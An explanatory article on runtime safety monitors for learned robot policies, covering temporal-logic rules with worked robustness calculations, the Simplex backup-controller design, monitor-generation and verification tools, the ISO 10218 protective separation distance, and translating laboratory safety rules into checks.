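# Auditable runtime safety monitors for learned robot policies

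## What is a runtime safety monitor, and why does a learned robot policy need one?

A runtime safety monitor is a component that checks whether a robot meets a safety condition while it operates, and reports the result. Engineers have long placed such checks around software that is too complex to prove correct. Learned robot policies are a recent and difficult case. A learned policy is a trained model, usually a large neural network, that maps the robot's observations to its actions. It contains no written instructions that a person could read to find out how the robot will behave in a given situation.

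Suppose a learned policy controls a robot arm carrying a cup of hot tea across a kitchen, past a person at the counter. The operators require the arm to slow down when the person is near. The policy may well do this most of the time, if the people who demonstrated the task did so. A monitor separately checks the arm's speed and its distance from the person against a written limit many times a second, whatever the policy outputs.

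### From camera images to motion

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, credits imitation learning with the strongest results in robot manipulation so far. Human operators steer a robot through tasks such as folding clothes or making coffee, and training adjusts a deep neural network until it produces similar control targets from similar sensor readings. Agia also finds that even the best of these policies fall well short of human reliability.

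The best of those products are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Developers start with a vision-language model, already trained on images and text from the web, and train it further on robot data. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while a newer group has fewer than one billion and runs on consumer graphics cards.

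Most VLAs for manipulation output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the model computes at once from a single observation. Kadam and Parsa write the policy as π(A_t | o_t), a probability distribution over chunks given an observation. Here o_t comprises the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings at time t, and A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+H−1}] holds H actions. Many models draw a chunk from this distribution by flow matching, which refines random noise into a sequence of actions. When the input, weights and solver settings are fixed, the noise sample alone determines the chunk, as *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) points out. The same observation can therefore lead to different motions.

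Policies output chunks because large models are slow. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, put one pass through a VLA at 50 to 300 milliseconds, whereas the servo loops that drive the joints need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. A chunk that covers half a second to two seconds lets the robot keep moving while the model computes the next one. However, camera images that arrive during the executed part of a chunk have no effect on that part. If the arm with the cup is executing a one-second chunk and the person steps forward just after it begins, the arm keeps its planned speed for most of that second. In the meantime, only the servo loops respond to a disturbance, by holding the commanded positions. When the arm meets resistance, whether from a stiff drawer or a person's hand, they push harder as the position error grows, until something yields or a limit trips.

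A developer can shorten the delay by executing only the first few actions of each chunk before computing a new one. The robot then responds sooner to changes, but the model must run more often, and the motion contains more joins between independently generated chunks (*What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, 2026). A monitor can evaluate its condition on every new sensor reading without waiting for the next chunk, and this alone would be a reason to keep it outside the policy.

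### What verification before use can and cannot do

Ideally, we would know before switching the robot on that it will never move fast near a person. Formal verification aims to prove properties like this. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as proving that, from every starting state in some set, a neural network controller in a given environment will produce only behaviour that satisfies a specification. The survey covers several families of methods, and each involves a trade-off.

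One family of methods replaces the continuous world with a finite model and checks the whole model. These methods can check complex requirements, including the order in which events happen and how often they recur. Researchers have used this approach to verify a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor with a laser scanner, assuming linear dynamics and a particular type of network. But the number of states grows very rapidly as the model gets larger, and Manganaris and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most cases to assume that a finite model can faithfully represent the environment.

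Reachability analysis scales better. It computes the set of all states the system could reach from its starting states. If that set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. The computed set must be at least as large as the true one, and early tools often overestimated it by too much to be useful. Later tools are tighter but still need a highly accurate, deterministic model of the system, and they have succeeded mostly in small simulations of quadrotors and simplified cars. A related technique, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, accounts for worst-case disturbances, but in its traditional form the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Neural networks can approximate the solution with less computation, though they generally need a great deal of simulated experience or a known model of the dynamics.

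Developers can also search for a certificate, a mathematical function whose existence proves a property of the system. A barrier function, for example, is a certificate whose values mark off a safe region and whose change over time shows whether the robot will stay inside. Certificates need no explicit model of the system and scale comparatively well, but they cover a narrow range of properties, such as staying within a region or settling at a target. A neural network trained to serve as a certificate may not be a valid one, because training tests the required conditions only on a finite sample of trajectories, so a separate solver has to check it.

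None of this yet applies to modern vision-language-action (VLA) models. Manganaris and colleagues report that many verification tools accept only shallow or moderately deep networks with a simple layered structure, while leading policies use transformers and diffusion models. Researchers have begun to extend the tools to these architectures, so the gap may narrow.

Besides network size, another obstacle is that a proof about the kitchen robot would need a description of every image its cameras might capture, including every person, sleeve, shadow and cluttered counter, and nobody has such a description. VLAs remain highly sensitive to changes in an object's shape, position and appearance, to lighting and to the wording of the instruction, and Agia considers some of the resulting failures difficult or impossible for designers to foresee. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with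 near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Larger training sets help, but Agia argues that everyday environments are so varied and changeable that any deployed policy will eventually meet a situation it handles badly.

Testing has a similar limit. Falsification searches systematically for situations in which the robot violates its specification. It works on larger systems than proof does and needs fewer assumptions. It is good at finding faults, but a search that finds none doesn't show that the robot meets its specification in situations the search didn't try.

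### Verdicts, false alarms and missed violations

Runtime monitoring avoids these difficulties because it checks only the run in progress, whereas verification covers all the behaviour a robot could show. A monitor therefore needs no model of the policy's internals. Manganaris and colleagues describe monitoring as considerably more scalable than verification, but with weaker guarantees. A monitor that checks only what has already happened can report a violation but cannot prevent it. Predictive monitors forecast the robot's upcoming motion to warn earlier, but they depend on the quality of the forecast.

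The monitor reads a trace, a time-stamped sequence of values such as the distance to the person and the speed of the arm. It outputs a verdict on whether the condition holds. The survey by Manganaris and colleagues divides monitors by where the condition comes from. An explicit monitor applies a written rule over named quantities, often in a temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time. Other monitors rely on an implicit notion of error. These include learned failure detectors, trained models that use no written rule to score how likely the policy is to fail. The survey reports that monitors with implicit specifications have been used successfully on real one-armed and two-armed robots, and that the general algorithms for explicit rules are less specialised for the errors of robot policies. Explicit monitors are therefore not clearly better in practice.

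A monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a violation. If it detects a coat on a chair as a person, the arm slows down unnecessarily. If a person stands where no camera can see them, the monitor reports no violation and the arm carries the cup past them at full speed. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. For example, a wider safety distance catches more dangerous approaches but also stops the robot more often when there is no danger, and operators who face constant stops have a reason to switch the monitor off.

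What a published error rate means depends on how researchers count these errors. Agia, who works on failure detection, scores whole runs. A run counts as a true positive if the policy fails and the detector gave a warning at any point, and as a true negative if the policy succeeds and the detector stayed silent throughout. The share of missed failures is then one minus the true positive rate, and the share of false alarms is one minus the true negative rate. A warning that comes after the failure can still count as a true positive, so Agia also reports detection time, the moment of the earliest warning. A single mistaken warning during a successful run makes the whole run count as a false alarm, however long the run was.

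### The Simplex architecture

A monitor's verdict is of little use unless it triggers a response. In many designs, a backup controller takes over from the learned policy. This backup is a simpler, better verified controller or stop routine, and for the arm with the cup it might only slow the arm smoothly to a low speed. The idea of a backup controller is older than robot learning and comes from industrial control.

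In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) address the difficulty of upgrading control software. They describe a factory line manager who refused a proven process improvement because the last change to the control code had halted production. The usual protection was to have several identical computers vote on each output, but this did not help with upgrades. If engineers upgraded a minority of the computers, the rest outvoted the upgraded ones and the upgrade had no effect. If they upgraded the majority and the new code had a bug, the whole system failed. The Simplex architecture instead combines controllers that may behave differently, provided that each satisfies the same basic requirements.

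To define those requirements, Sha and his co-authors sorted the states of the physical system into three classes. Mishap states involve damage or injury, operational states are those the application needs to do its work, and hazardous states lie in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state. The classes and the margin describe only the physical system and place no conditions on a controller's internal state, so the scheme applies equally well to a controller whose internals nobody understands.

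Sha gave the idea its best-known form in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) summarises it as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem, so that the whole system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Engineers have a slow sorting program they have proved correct and a fast one they cannot prove correct. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not alter its items, check in a single pass that the result is in order, and set a timer. If the result is late or out of order, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct even if the fast program is badly broken.

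Control is harder, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's architecture instead checks something easier, whether the system would still be within its stability margin after the command. It rejects commands that might lead to instability and lets the rest through. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one derived from the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the region where the secondary controller can keep it stable.

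In the kitchen, the learned policy plays the role of the sophisticated controller, but the design's conditions may not hold. Sha requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple one, and that the simple part always runs on time. A monitor that shares an overloaded processor with a VLA could violate both requirements. The 1995 design also assumes that the state of the physical system is observable, which is reasonable for a valve's position or a joint's angle, but much less so for a person whom the robot perceives only through its cameras.

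### Three tests of auditability

A monitor may work well even if an outsider cannot check it. Suppose the tea scalds the person, and an investigator independent of the manufacturer wants to establish what the monitor did. The monitor is auditable if the investigator can read its rule, recompute its verdict from the record, and trace the action that followed.

To read the rule, the investigator needs it stated precisely enough to decide each case. "Slow down when the person is near" is too vague until someone defines "near" and "slow" and specifies how quickly the arm must respond. To recompute the verdict, the investigator also needs the trace and the version of the rule in force at the time. Applying that rule to the recorded distances and speeds should give the monitor's verdict. A learned failure detector could pass this recomputation test if the manufacturer had kept its weights and inputs,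 since anyone could rerun the model and get the same score. It would still fail the readability test, because the investigator would have no rule to check the score against.

Tracing the action means checking whether a command to slow down went out after the verdict, when it went out, and how the arm then moved. A correct verdict protects nobody if it never reaches the motors, and a record that ends with the verdict would not show that fault.

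An auditable monitor can still be unsafe. Its rule might let the arm get far too close to the person. The investigator could then confirm that the monitor followed its rule, but could also see that the rule was at fault, and someone could correct it.

Auditing a monitor is also a different task from explaining the policy. Agia notes that monitoring can prevent unsafe outcomes without showing why a policy behaves as it does, and addresses that question with a separate method, which traces successes and failures back to individual training demonstrations. Some VLAs write out a plan in words before they act. Kadam and Parsa report that one such technique, embodied chain-of-thought, raised the success rate of the OpenVLA model by 28 percentage points. Such text may help an engineer find a fault, but it is another output of the same network, and an outsider cannot recompute the arm's motion from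 it. The investigator in the kitchen does not need this text, because the recorded distances, speeds, verdicts and commands are enough to establish whether the arm broke the rule and whether the monitor responded in time, even if nobody ever finds out why the policy moved the cup so close to the person.

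## How does an explicit monitor reach its verdict?

An explicit monitor compares each of its named quantities with a threshold, combines the comparisons over time according to a formula, and updates the result at every new reading. For the arm carrying hot tea, two quantities are enough, the arm's distance d from the nearest person and its speed v. Suppose the operators replace "slow down when the person is near" with the rule that whenever d is below 0.5 m, v must be at most 0.25 m/s at some moment within the next 0.3 seconds. The thresholds are illustrative.

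### From readings to a formula

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs exchange messages over named channels called topics. A monitor can subscribe to the topics that carry d and v. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes online monitoring, which checks readings as they arrive, from offline monitoring, which checks a recording afterwards. An investigator who recomputes a verdict is monitoring offline with the same formula. Both kinds of monitoring use whatever distance the robot's perception software supplies.

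A comparison such as d < 0.5 is a predicate, which is true or false at each instant. Temporal logic joins predicates into statements about a whole run. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds four main operators to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". As Manganaris and colleagues define them, "next A" requires A at the following step, "always A" requires it now and at every later step, and "eventually A" requires it now or at some later step. "A until B" requires A at every step until B becomes true, and B must eventually become true. LTL in its original form describes infinite runs, but a robot's run ends, so monitors often use LTL over finite traces (LTLf), in which "always A" requires A at every step through the last and "eventually A" requires it by the last step.

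Software can turn an LTLf formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that makes one move per reading and needs to store only its current state. Suppose the arm must not tilt the cup until the cup is over the table. The automaton starts in a waiting state. If the cup reaches the table first, the automaton moves to a state that allows tilting. If the cup tilts first, the automaton moves to a violation state and stays there.

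*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang et al., 2026) uses automata like this to check VLAs in simulated household tasks. It checks only conditions that must always hold and ordering rules like the one about tilting, because a violation of either happens at a definite step and nothing the robot does later can undo it. Anyone can reproduce the verdicts from the recorded trajectory, without a learned model to judge them. However, the predicates come from the simulator's exact data about the scene, which a robot in a real kitchen lacks.

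LTL counts steps and has no notion of seconds or of "how much". Signal temporal logic (STL) adds both, with thresholds on measured quantities and time intervals on the operators. In STL the tea rule becomes:

always ( d < 0.5 → eventually[0, 0.3] v ≤ 0.25 )

An STL formula also has a robustness, a number that is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when the trace violates it. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, present a software library that computes this number. It builds the robustness of a formula from the robustness of its parts, written ρ here:

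| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| x > c | x − c |
| x < c | c − x |
| not A | −ρ(A) |
| A and B | the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| A or B | the larger of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| always[a, b] A | the smallest ρ(A) between t + a and t + b |
| eventually[a, b] A | the largest ρ(A) between t + a and t + b |

"If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B). If the robustness is exactly zero, the trace is on the boundary, and the verdict depends on whether the rule allows the threshold value.

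### The tea rule on seven readings

Suppose the monitor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds while the arm approaches the person. In each row below, the last column shows the larger of the two values before it.

| t (s) | d (m) | v (m/s) | d − 0.5 | Largest 0.25 − v in the next 0.3 s | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.17 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
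| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.55 | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.31 | −0.07 | at least 0.05 | at least 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.22 | −0.08 | at least 0.05 | at least 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.20 | −0.08 | at least 0.05 | at least 0.05 |

At t = 0.2 s the person is 0.46 m away, so the arm has to slow down. The speeds from then until the deadline are 0.55, 0.42, 0.31 and 0.22 m/s. Subtracting each from 0.25 gives −0.30, −0.17, −0.06 and 0.03, and "eventually" keeps the largest, 0.03. At the first two instants the person is more than 0.5 m away, so the rule holds whatever the speed. "Always" then takes the smallest value in the last column, so the run passes by 0.03. The windows of the last three rows run past the end of the recording, but the missing speeds could only raise a maximum, so these rows cannot lower the result.

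This margin is in speed. The arm had no margin in time because it met the limit exactly at the deadline, so the run would have failed if the arm had braked one reading later. Yamaguchi and colleagues mention a complementary measure, time robustness, which is how far a signal could shift in time before the verdict changed.

When the arm slows with so little time to spare, the verdict can depend on how the monitor treats time. RTAMT offers a discrete-time version, which counts readings, and a dense-time version, which uses the time stamps and treats each reading as constant until the next one. Suppose the reading of 0.22 m/s had been stamped 0.51 s instead of 0.50 s. The discrete-time version would still pass the run, because the arm slowed within three readings, but the dense-time version would fail it by 0.04. An investigator therefore needs to know which version the robot used.

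The values in the last column also mix units: 0.20 and 0.08 are in metres, while 0.03 and 0.05 are in metres per second, so taking the smallest compares a length with a speed. The operators should first divide each quantity by a chosen scale. If they use the thresholds as scales (0.5 m and 0.25 m/s), the first four values become 0.40, 0.16, 0.12 and 0.20, and the closest call is still at t = 0.2 s. With scales of 2 m and 0.5 m/s, they become 0.10, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.10, and the closest call moves to t = 0.1 s. Scaling by positive numbers never turns a pass into a failure, but the written rule should include the scales because they change the size of the margin and which moment draws an investigator's attention.

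Combining both quantities in one number can also make a serious violation look slight. Suppose the person stands 0.49 m away and the arm keeps moving at 0.60 m/s. The robustness is the larger of −0.01 and −0.35. The result, −0.01, is close to zero only because the rule would not have applied if the person had stood a centimetre further away.

Yamaguchi and colleagues implement a variant of STL that avoids this by separating inputs from outputs. Its "output robustness" holds the inputs fixed and measures only how far the outputs are from the limit. With distance as the input and speed as the output, the run at 0.49 m fails by 0.35 m/s. On the seven-reading trace, output robustness is infinite at the first two instants, where the rule doesn't limit the arm's speed, and then 0.03 and 0.05 m/s. The separation is imperfect here because the arm's movement also changes the distance.

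Counting runs in which a rule never applied as passes can make a policy look much safer than it is. In ManiGuard's tests, VLAs that had not been fine-tuned on the benchmark's demonstrations appeared safe in 78 to 83% of runs, but many of these runs were safe only because the robot did nothing. Of the runs in which the robot engaged with a task object, 30 to 54% broke the specification.

### Why a verdict can be "not yet known"

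While the robot is still moving, the monitor has only part of the table. At t = 0.2 s, its readings show a person nearby and a fast arm, but not whether the arm will slow down in time, so the right verdict is "not yet known". The verdict becomes "satisfied" as soon as the speed drops to 0.25 m/s, but it becomes "violated" only when the deadline arrives without such a drop. If the arm had kept moving at 0.55 m/s, the monitor could not have reported a violation until t = 0.5 s. By then the arm would have travelled another 16 or 17 cm, possibly towards a person who had been 46 cm away.

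A single violation permanently breaks an "always" rule that has no end point, but no amount of correct behaviour can confirm the rule while the robot is still running.

*Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues, 2026) shows a simple way to track open verdicts. Its monitors use metric temporal logic (MTL), which adds time limits to LTL's operators but keeps predicates that are only true or false. The monitor holds a queue with one cell for each recent step, marked true, false or "maybe". For "v ≤ 0.25 within the next three steps", every new step adds a "maybe". If the arm is now slow enough, every "maybe" in the window becomes true. If it isn't, only the oldest cell in the window can become false, because only its deadline has arrived.

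On the tea trace, the cells for t = 0 and t = 0.1 s become false at 0.3 and 0.4 s, respectively. This does not cause a violation because the person was still far enough away at t = 0 and t = 0.1 s. At 0.5 s, the reading of 0.22 m/s makes the cells for 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 s true.

RTAMT can postpone every verdict by the formula's horizon, which is how far into the future the formula refers. For the tea rule, this is 0.3 seconds. RTAMT rewrites the rule to refer only to the past, so that if the person was within 0.5 m exactly 0.3 seconds ago, the arm must have been slow enough at some moment since. The values 0.20, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.05 then arrive at 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 s. Each value is final when it arrives, but it may arrive later than necessary. The value for t = 0.3 s arrives at 0.6 s, although the arm's compliance was already certain at 0.5 s.

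Yamaguchi and colleagues also review methods that give some information sooner. One, by Deshmukh and colleagues, computes the smallest and largest robustness the run could still end up with. For the instant t = 0.2 s, the monitor computes a range of −0.04 to 0.25 at 0.4 s (the speed cannot fall below zero), and this range shrinks to 0.03 at the deadline. The range is always correct, but here it isn't much help until the last reading.

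Another method, by Dokhanchi and colleagues, uses a model of the system to predict future readings. A very crude model would assume that the arm's speed keeps changing by the same amount as in the last step. At t = 0.3 s the speed has just dropped by 0.13 m/s, so the model predicts 0.16 m/s at the 0.5 s deadline, and the monitor can forecast a pass 0.2 s early. One reading earlier, when the arm has only begun to brake, the same model predicts 0.40 m/s and the monitor raises a false alarm.

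A monitor can also build the prediction into the named quantities themselves. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) describe such a rule for keeping a drone clear of other aircraft in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*. If s is the other aircraft's relative horizontal position and w its relative velocity, the time to closest approach is T = −(s·w)/(w·w), and the distance at that moment is the length of s + Tw. The horizontal condition is violated if the aircraft are already too close, or if the predicted distance is too small and T is short. The monitor raises an alarm when this condition and a similar vertical one are both violated. The rule needs only current readings, so it gives a verdict at every step, and an outsider can redo the prediction with a calculator. It assumes that both aircraft hold their present course and speed, which is a poorer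 assumption for a person moving around a kitchen.

### Tools that generate monitors

Several tools generate the monitor from the written rule, so engineers don't have to program it by hand. RTAMT takes an STL formula as text, subscribes to the ROS topics it names, and publishes a robustness value at each cycle. On a desktop computer with a 3.7 GHz processor, its slowest configuration took about 0.5 milliseconds per reading, and its C++ version ran roughly ten times faster than its Python version. A robot's onboard computer may well be slower, but half a millisecond is a small fraction of the 20 milliseconds between servo targets and an even smaller fraction of the time a VLA needs for one pass.

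Yamaguchi and colleagues tried RTAMT on a simulated Toyota Human Support Robot, with one formula against collisions and one each for perception, path planning and control. When they deliberately gave the robot wrong waypoints, it violated the planning formula before it hit a desk, while still satisfying the perception and control formulas. Checking each component separately can therefore help locate a fault as well as report it. However, the collision formula relied on exact positions from the simulator, so the result doesn't show that the method would work as well with real sensors.

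Copilot, which NASA uses for experimental drones and rovers, generates C code from a description of how streams of readings combine. It first rejects rules that depend on future values or need an unlimited history. Each stored stream becomes a ring buffer, a fixed-length array in which each new value overwrites the oldest. At ten readings a second, the past form of the tea rule would need only the last four values of d and v. The generated code contains no loops or recursion, and its memory use never grows.

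Other tools run the monitor on separate hardware, which also keeps it from competing with the policy for processor time. In RTLola, engineers likewise write rules as operations on streams. *FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties* (2020) explains that they can compute an upper limit on the monitor's memory before the robot runs. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) reports building such a monitor into the uncrewed aircraft superARTIS. The monitor runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

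R2U2 also runs on FPGAs. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, one of its observers immediately reports true, false or unknown, and another gives the definite answer later, within a known delay. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that engineers have integrated R2U2 and Copilot into aircraft.

The memory and processing time a monitor needs depend mainly on how far ahead the rule looks and how many operators it has. Hebballi and colleagues report that, for a common type of software monitor, memory and processing time per reading both grow in proportion to the product of the two. Their own design is a fixed circuit that users reprogram with new formulas. Design tools and simulation, rather than tests of a finished chip, indicate that it would occupy 0.55 mm² in a 32-nanometre manufacturing process and handle 1.25 billion readings a second. The circuit accepts up to 16 predicates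 and 16 operators, and no operator may look more than 256 steps ahead. The tea rule's 0.3-second deadline takes three steps at ten readings a second, but at a thousand readings a second it would take 300 steps and exceed that limit. The circuit also gives only true-or-false verdicts, without a robustness value.

A monitor that intercepts messages between programs can slow the robot more by holding messages than by checking them. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024) extends a ROS monitoring tool to services, in which one program sends a request to another and waits for the reply. In its tests, checking a service added negligible delay, but the delay became substantial when the monitor also had to put messages from different channels in order before passing them on. Ordering can also cause a deadlock if the monitor holds a message while waiting for another that depends on it. A monitor that only listens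 avoids both problems but cannot block a message.

### Verifying the monitor's own code

An investigator who recomputes the verdict from the tea rule assumes that the program on the robot applied the same rule. But the monitor's code, or the tool that generated it, could contain a mistake. Scott and colleagues distinguish validation, which checks whether the rule expresses what its authors intended, from verification, which checks whether the generated code correctly implements the rule.

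CopilotVerifier, a verification tool for Copilot, produces a new proof for each monitor that Copilot's compiler generates, because proving the compiler itself correct would take years. The tool treats the rule and the C program as two machines running side by side. It shows that they start in matching states, that one step from any pair of matching states leads to another matching pair, and that both raise the same alarms with the same values. The two must then agree on every possible sequence of readings. For a small example, a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, the proof consists of 5 checks on the starting state and 44 on the step, and an automatic solver handles them all.

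The tool found errors in Copilot, all of which Copilot's developers have since fixed. In one, the generated code for a function that returns the sign of a number gave 1 for an input of zero, where Copilot's definition gives 0. With this error, an investigator who recomputed a verdict from the written rule could have got a different answer from the robot's, even though the rule, the readings and the log were all correct. According to *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems*, an earlier method of checking Copilot's output looked only for certain arithmetic errors and did not test whether the code followed the rule.

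The proof still depends on several assumptions. CopilotVerifier checks the program as compiled by Clang, a widely used C compiler, with optimisation off. If engineers deploy a version compiled with optimisation on, they rely on Clang to preserve the program's behaviour. For decimal arithmetic, the default proof shows only that the rule and the code apply the same operations in the same order, not that each operation gives an accurate result. The proof does not cover the code that responds to an alarm, so the engineers who write that code must make sure it does not corrupt the monitor's memory.

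NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors verified in this way on drones, where they warned of dangerous mode changes such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify the flights, the team combined the proof with randomised tests showing that the monitors did not crash and used limited time and memory. CopilotVerifier can also print each step of a proof with a plain description of what it establishes, so a certification auditor can follow the argument. Scott and colleagues say they are still working to make this evidence acceptable to auditors, and plan to work with them on the format.

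## Where do the monitor's rules come from, and what can they miss?

The tea rule's thresholds of 0.5 m and 0.25 m/s still need justification, because a proof that the monitor's code implements the rule does not show that the rule is good. Engineers normally derive such numbers from a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways a robot could injure someone, estimate how likely and severe each injury would be, and choose a measure against it. For familiar hazards, a safety standard may already supply the measure and even a formula. Researchers also automatically translate written safety instructions into rules, or write rules by hand for a benchmark.

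### The protective separation distance

ISO 10218 is an international safety standard for industrial robots. One of its methods for letting people and robots share a workspace is speed and separation monitoring, which slows or stops the robot early enough that it comes to rest before anyone reaches it. The distance between the two must never fall below the protective separation distance, S_p. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) lists the terms that make up this distance:

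S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

| Term | Meaning | Arm with the tea |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | the person's travel until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | the robot's travel before it starts to brake | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 m |
| S_s | the robot's travel while braking | 0.6 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.09 m |
| C | how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | 0.08 m |
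| Z_d, Z_r | uncertainty about the positions of the person and the robot | 0.02 m each |

In this example the arm moves at 0.6 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate for 0.3 seconds. The person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed that the related standard ISO 13855 prescribes, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). The first three terms add up to 0.79 m. The allowances in the last two rows, which are sample values from *Distributed Virtual Model Control*, raise the total to 0.91 m.

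The tea rule's 0.5 m is therefore much too short. The person and the arm approach each other at a combined 2.2 m/s, so they cover half a metre in about 0.23 seconds, but the rule allows the arm 0.3 seconds to slow down. An arm that kept its speed until just before that deadline would hit the person while the verdict was still "not yet known". If the collision then slowed the arm below 0.25 m/s before the deadline, the verdict would change to "satisfied". An investigator who recomputed the verdict from the log would get the same result, even though the rule is wrong.

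The required distance depends heavily on how fast people are assumed to move. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* used 0.8 m/s because its workspace was small. At that speed, the tea example needs only 0.47 m before allowances, so 0.5 m looks adequate. For a reaching hand or arm, ISO 13855 prescribes 2 m/s, which gives 0.95 m. An investigator who finds "0.5 m" in a configuration file cannot judge it without knowing the assumed speed.

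The symbols also need explaining, because C means different things in different papers. In the formula above, C is an intrusion distance, but in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) it covers the uncertainty of the perception system. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses C for a minimum distance of 0.25 m that also allows for errors in predicting the person's movement.

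A fixed distance is also a crude way to apply the formula, because a slower arm needs less room. Parma and colleagues give the usual alternative, a speed limit that varies with the current distance d:

v_max = √( v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a(d − C) ) − a·T_r − v_h

v_h is the person's speed, T_r the reaction time and a the braking rate, which is 2 m/s² for the arm with the tea. Without allowances, the limit is exactly 0.6 m/s at 0.79 m, as expected, and 0.34 m/s at 0.5 m. Setting C to the 0.12 m of allowances from the table lowers the limit at 0.5 m to 0.23 m/s, so even the rule's second threshold, 0.25 m/s, is slightly too high. Setting C to the 0.25 m that Parma and colleagues use lowers it to 0.10 m/s.

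The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) has moved the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on collaborative robots, to ISO 10218-2:2025, though papers from 2025 and 2026 still cite the older document. Clause 5.14.5 of the new standard covers speed and separation monitoring, and Annex L gives the distance. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) traces the annex to clause 5.5.4 of the older document. Annex L is normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard must follow it, although whether the law requires them to meet the standard is a separate question.

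This standard does not cover a robot in a private kitchen, because it excludes household products, service robots that the public can approach, and any place open to people other than working adults. The operators could still use the formula, but they would have to reconsider its inputs, because a child can run faster than 1.6 m/s.

The stopping time may also be hard to determine. For a walking humanoid robot, it depends on how the robot balances and where it is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety* therefore estimates its separation distance from the worst measured stop and does not claim that the distance is certified.

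### Translating laboratory rules

A standard can supply a formula for a common factory hazard, but many other safety rules exist only as sentences in manuals written for people. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tried to turn such sentences into monitors for laboratory robots. They collected 203 rules from safety manuals, chemical hazard statements, reference works and experts, then paraphrased them to obtain 812 examples. Five reviewers checked every example against its formal version.

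The formal version has six fields. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach, they are:

- the type of constraint (chemical incompatibility)
- the substances (hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite)
- the actions that activate the rule (pouring, transferring, mixing)
- the condition (the destination must not already contain an incompatible substance)
- the severity (high)
- the response (block the action)

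Yang and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on these examples to fill in the fields, and conventional software helps it identify the substances. A compiler then picks a matching check from a fixed library and rejects any rule it cannot convert. While the robot works, the resulting monitor compares each action the policy proposes with the state of the laboratory, then allows, modifies or blocks it. The language model is not used at this stage, so anyone with the six fields and the recorded state can recompute the verdict.

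The translation is the weak point. Yang and colleagues tested the model on rules from a type of source it had not seen in training. It was fairly good at identifying which actions a rule applies to, with an F1 score of 79.4 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of correct labels the model finds with the share of its labels that are correct.) But it reproduced the exact condition in only 23.1% of cases. A more lenient measure gave 36.7, though it can penalise harmless differences such as "temp > 80" against "80 < temp". Given these error rates, a person should read the six fields before a robot relies on them, which is practical because they are short.

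Yang and colleagues report that unsafe events fell from 39.5% with rules that the language model translated before its training to 23.8% with rules that the full system translated. Both groups of robots had monitors, so the drop measures the value of better translation rather than the value of having a monitor.

A separate test replayed 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe. Monitors compiled from the trained model's translations caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios, and monitors compiled from the reviewers' own, correct translations caught 54. All the systems missed the other 16 because the library had no suitable check for them. For example, it had no check for reactions that give off heat.

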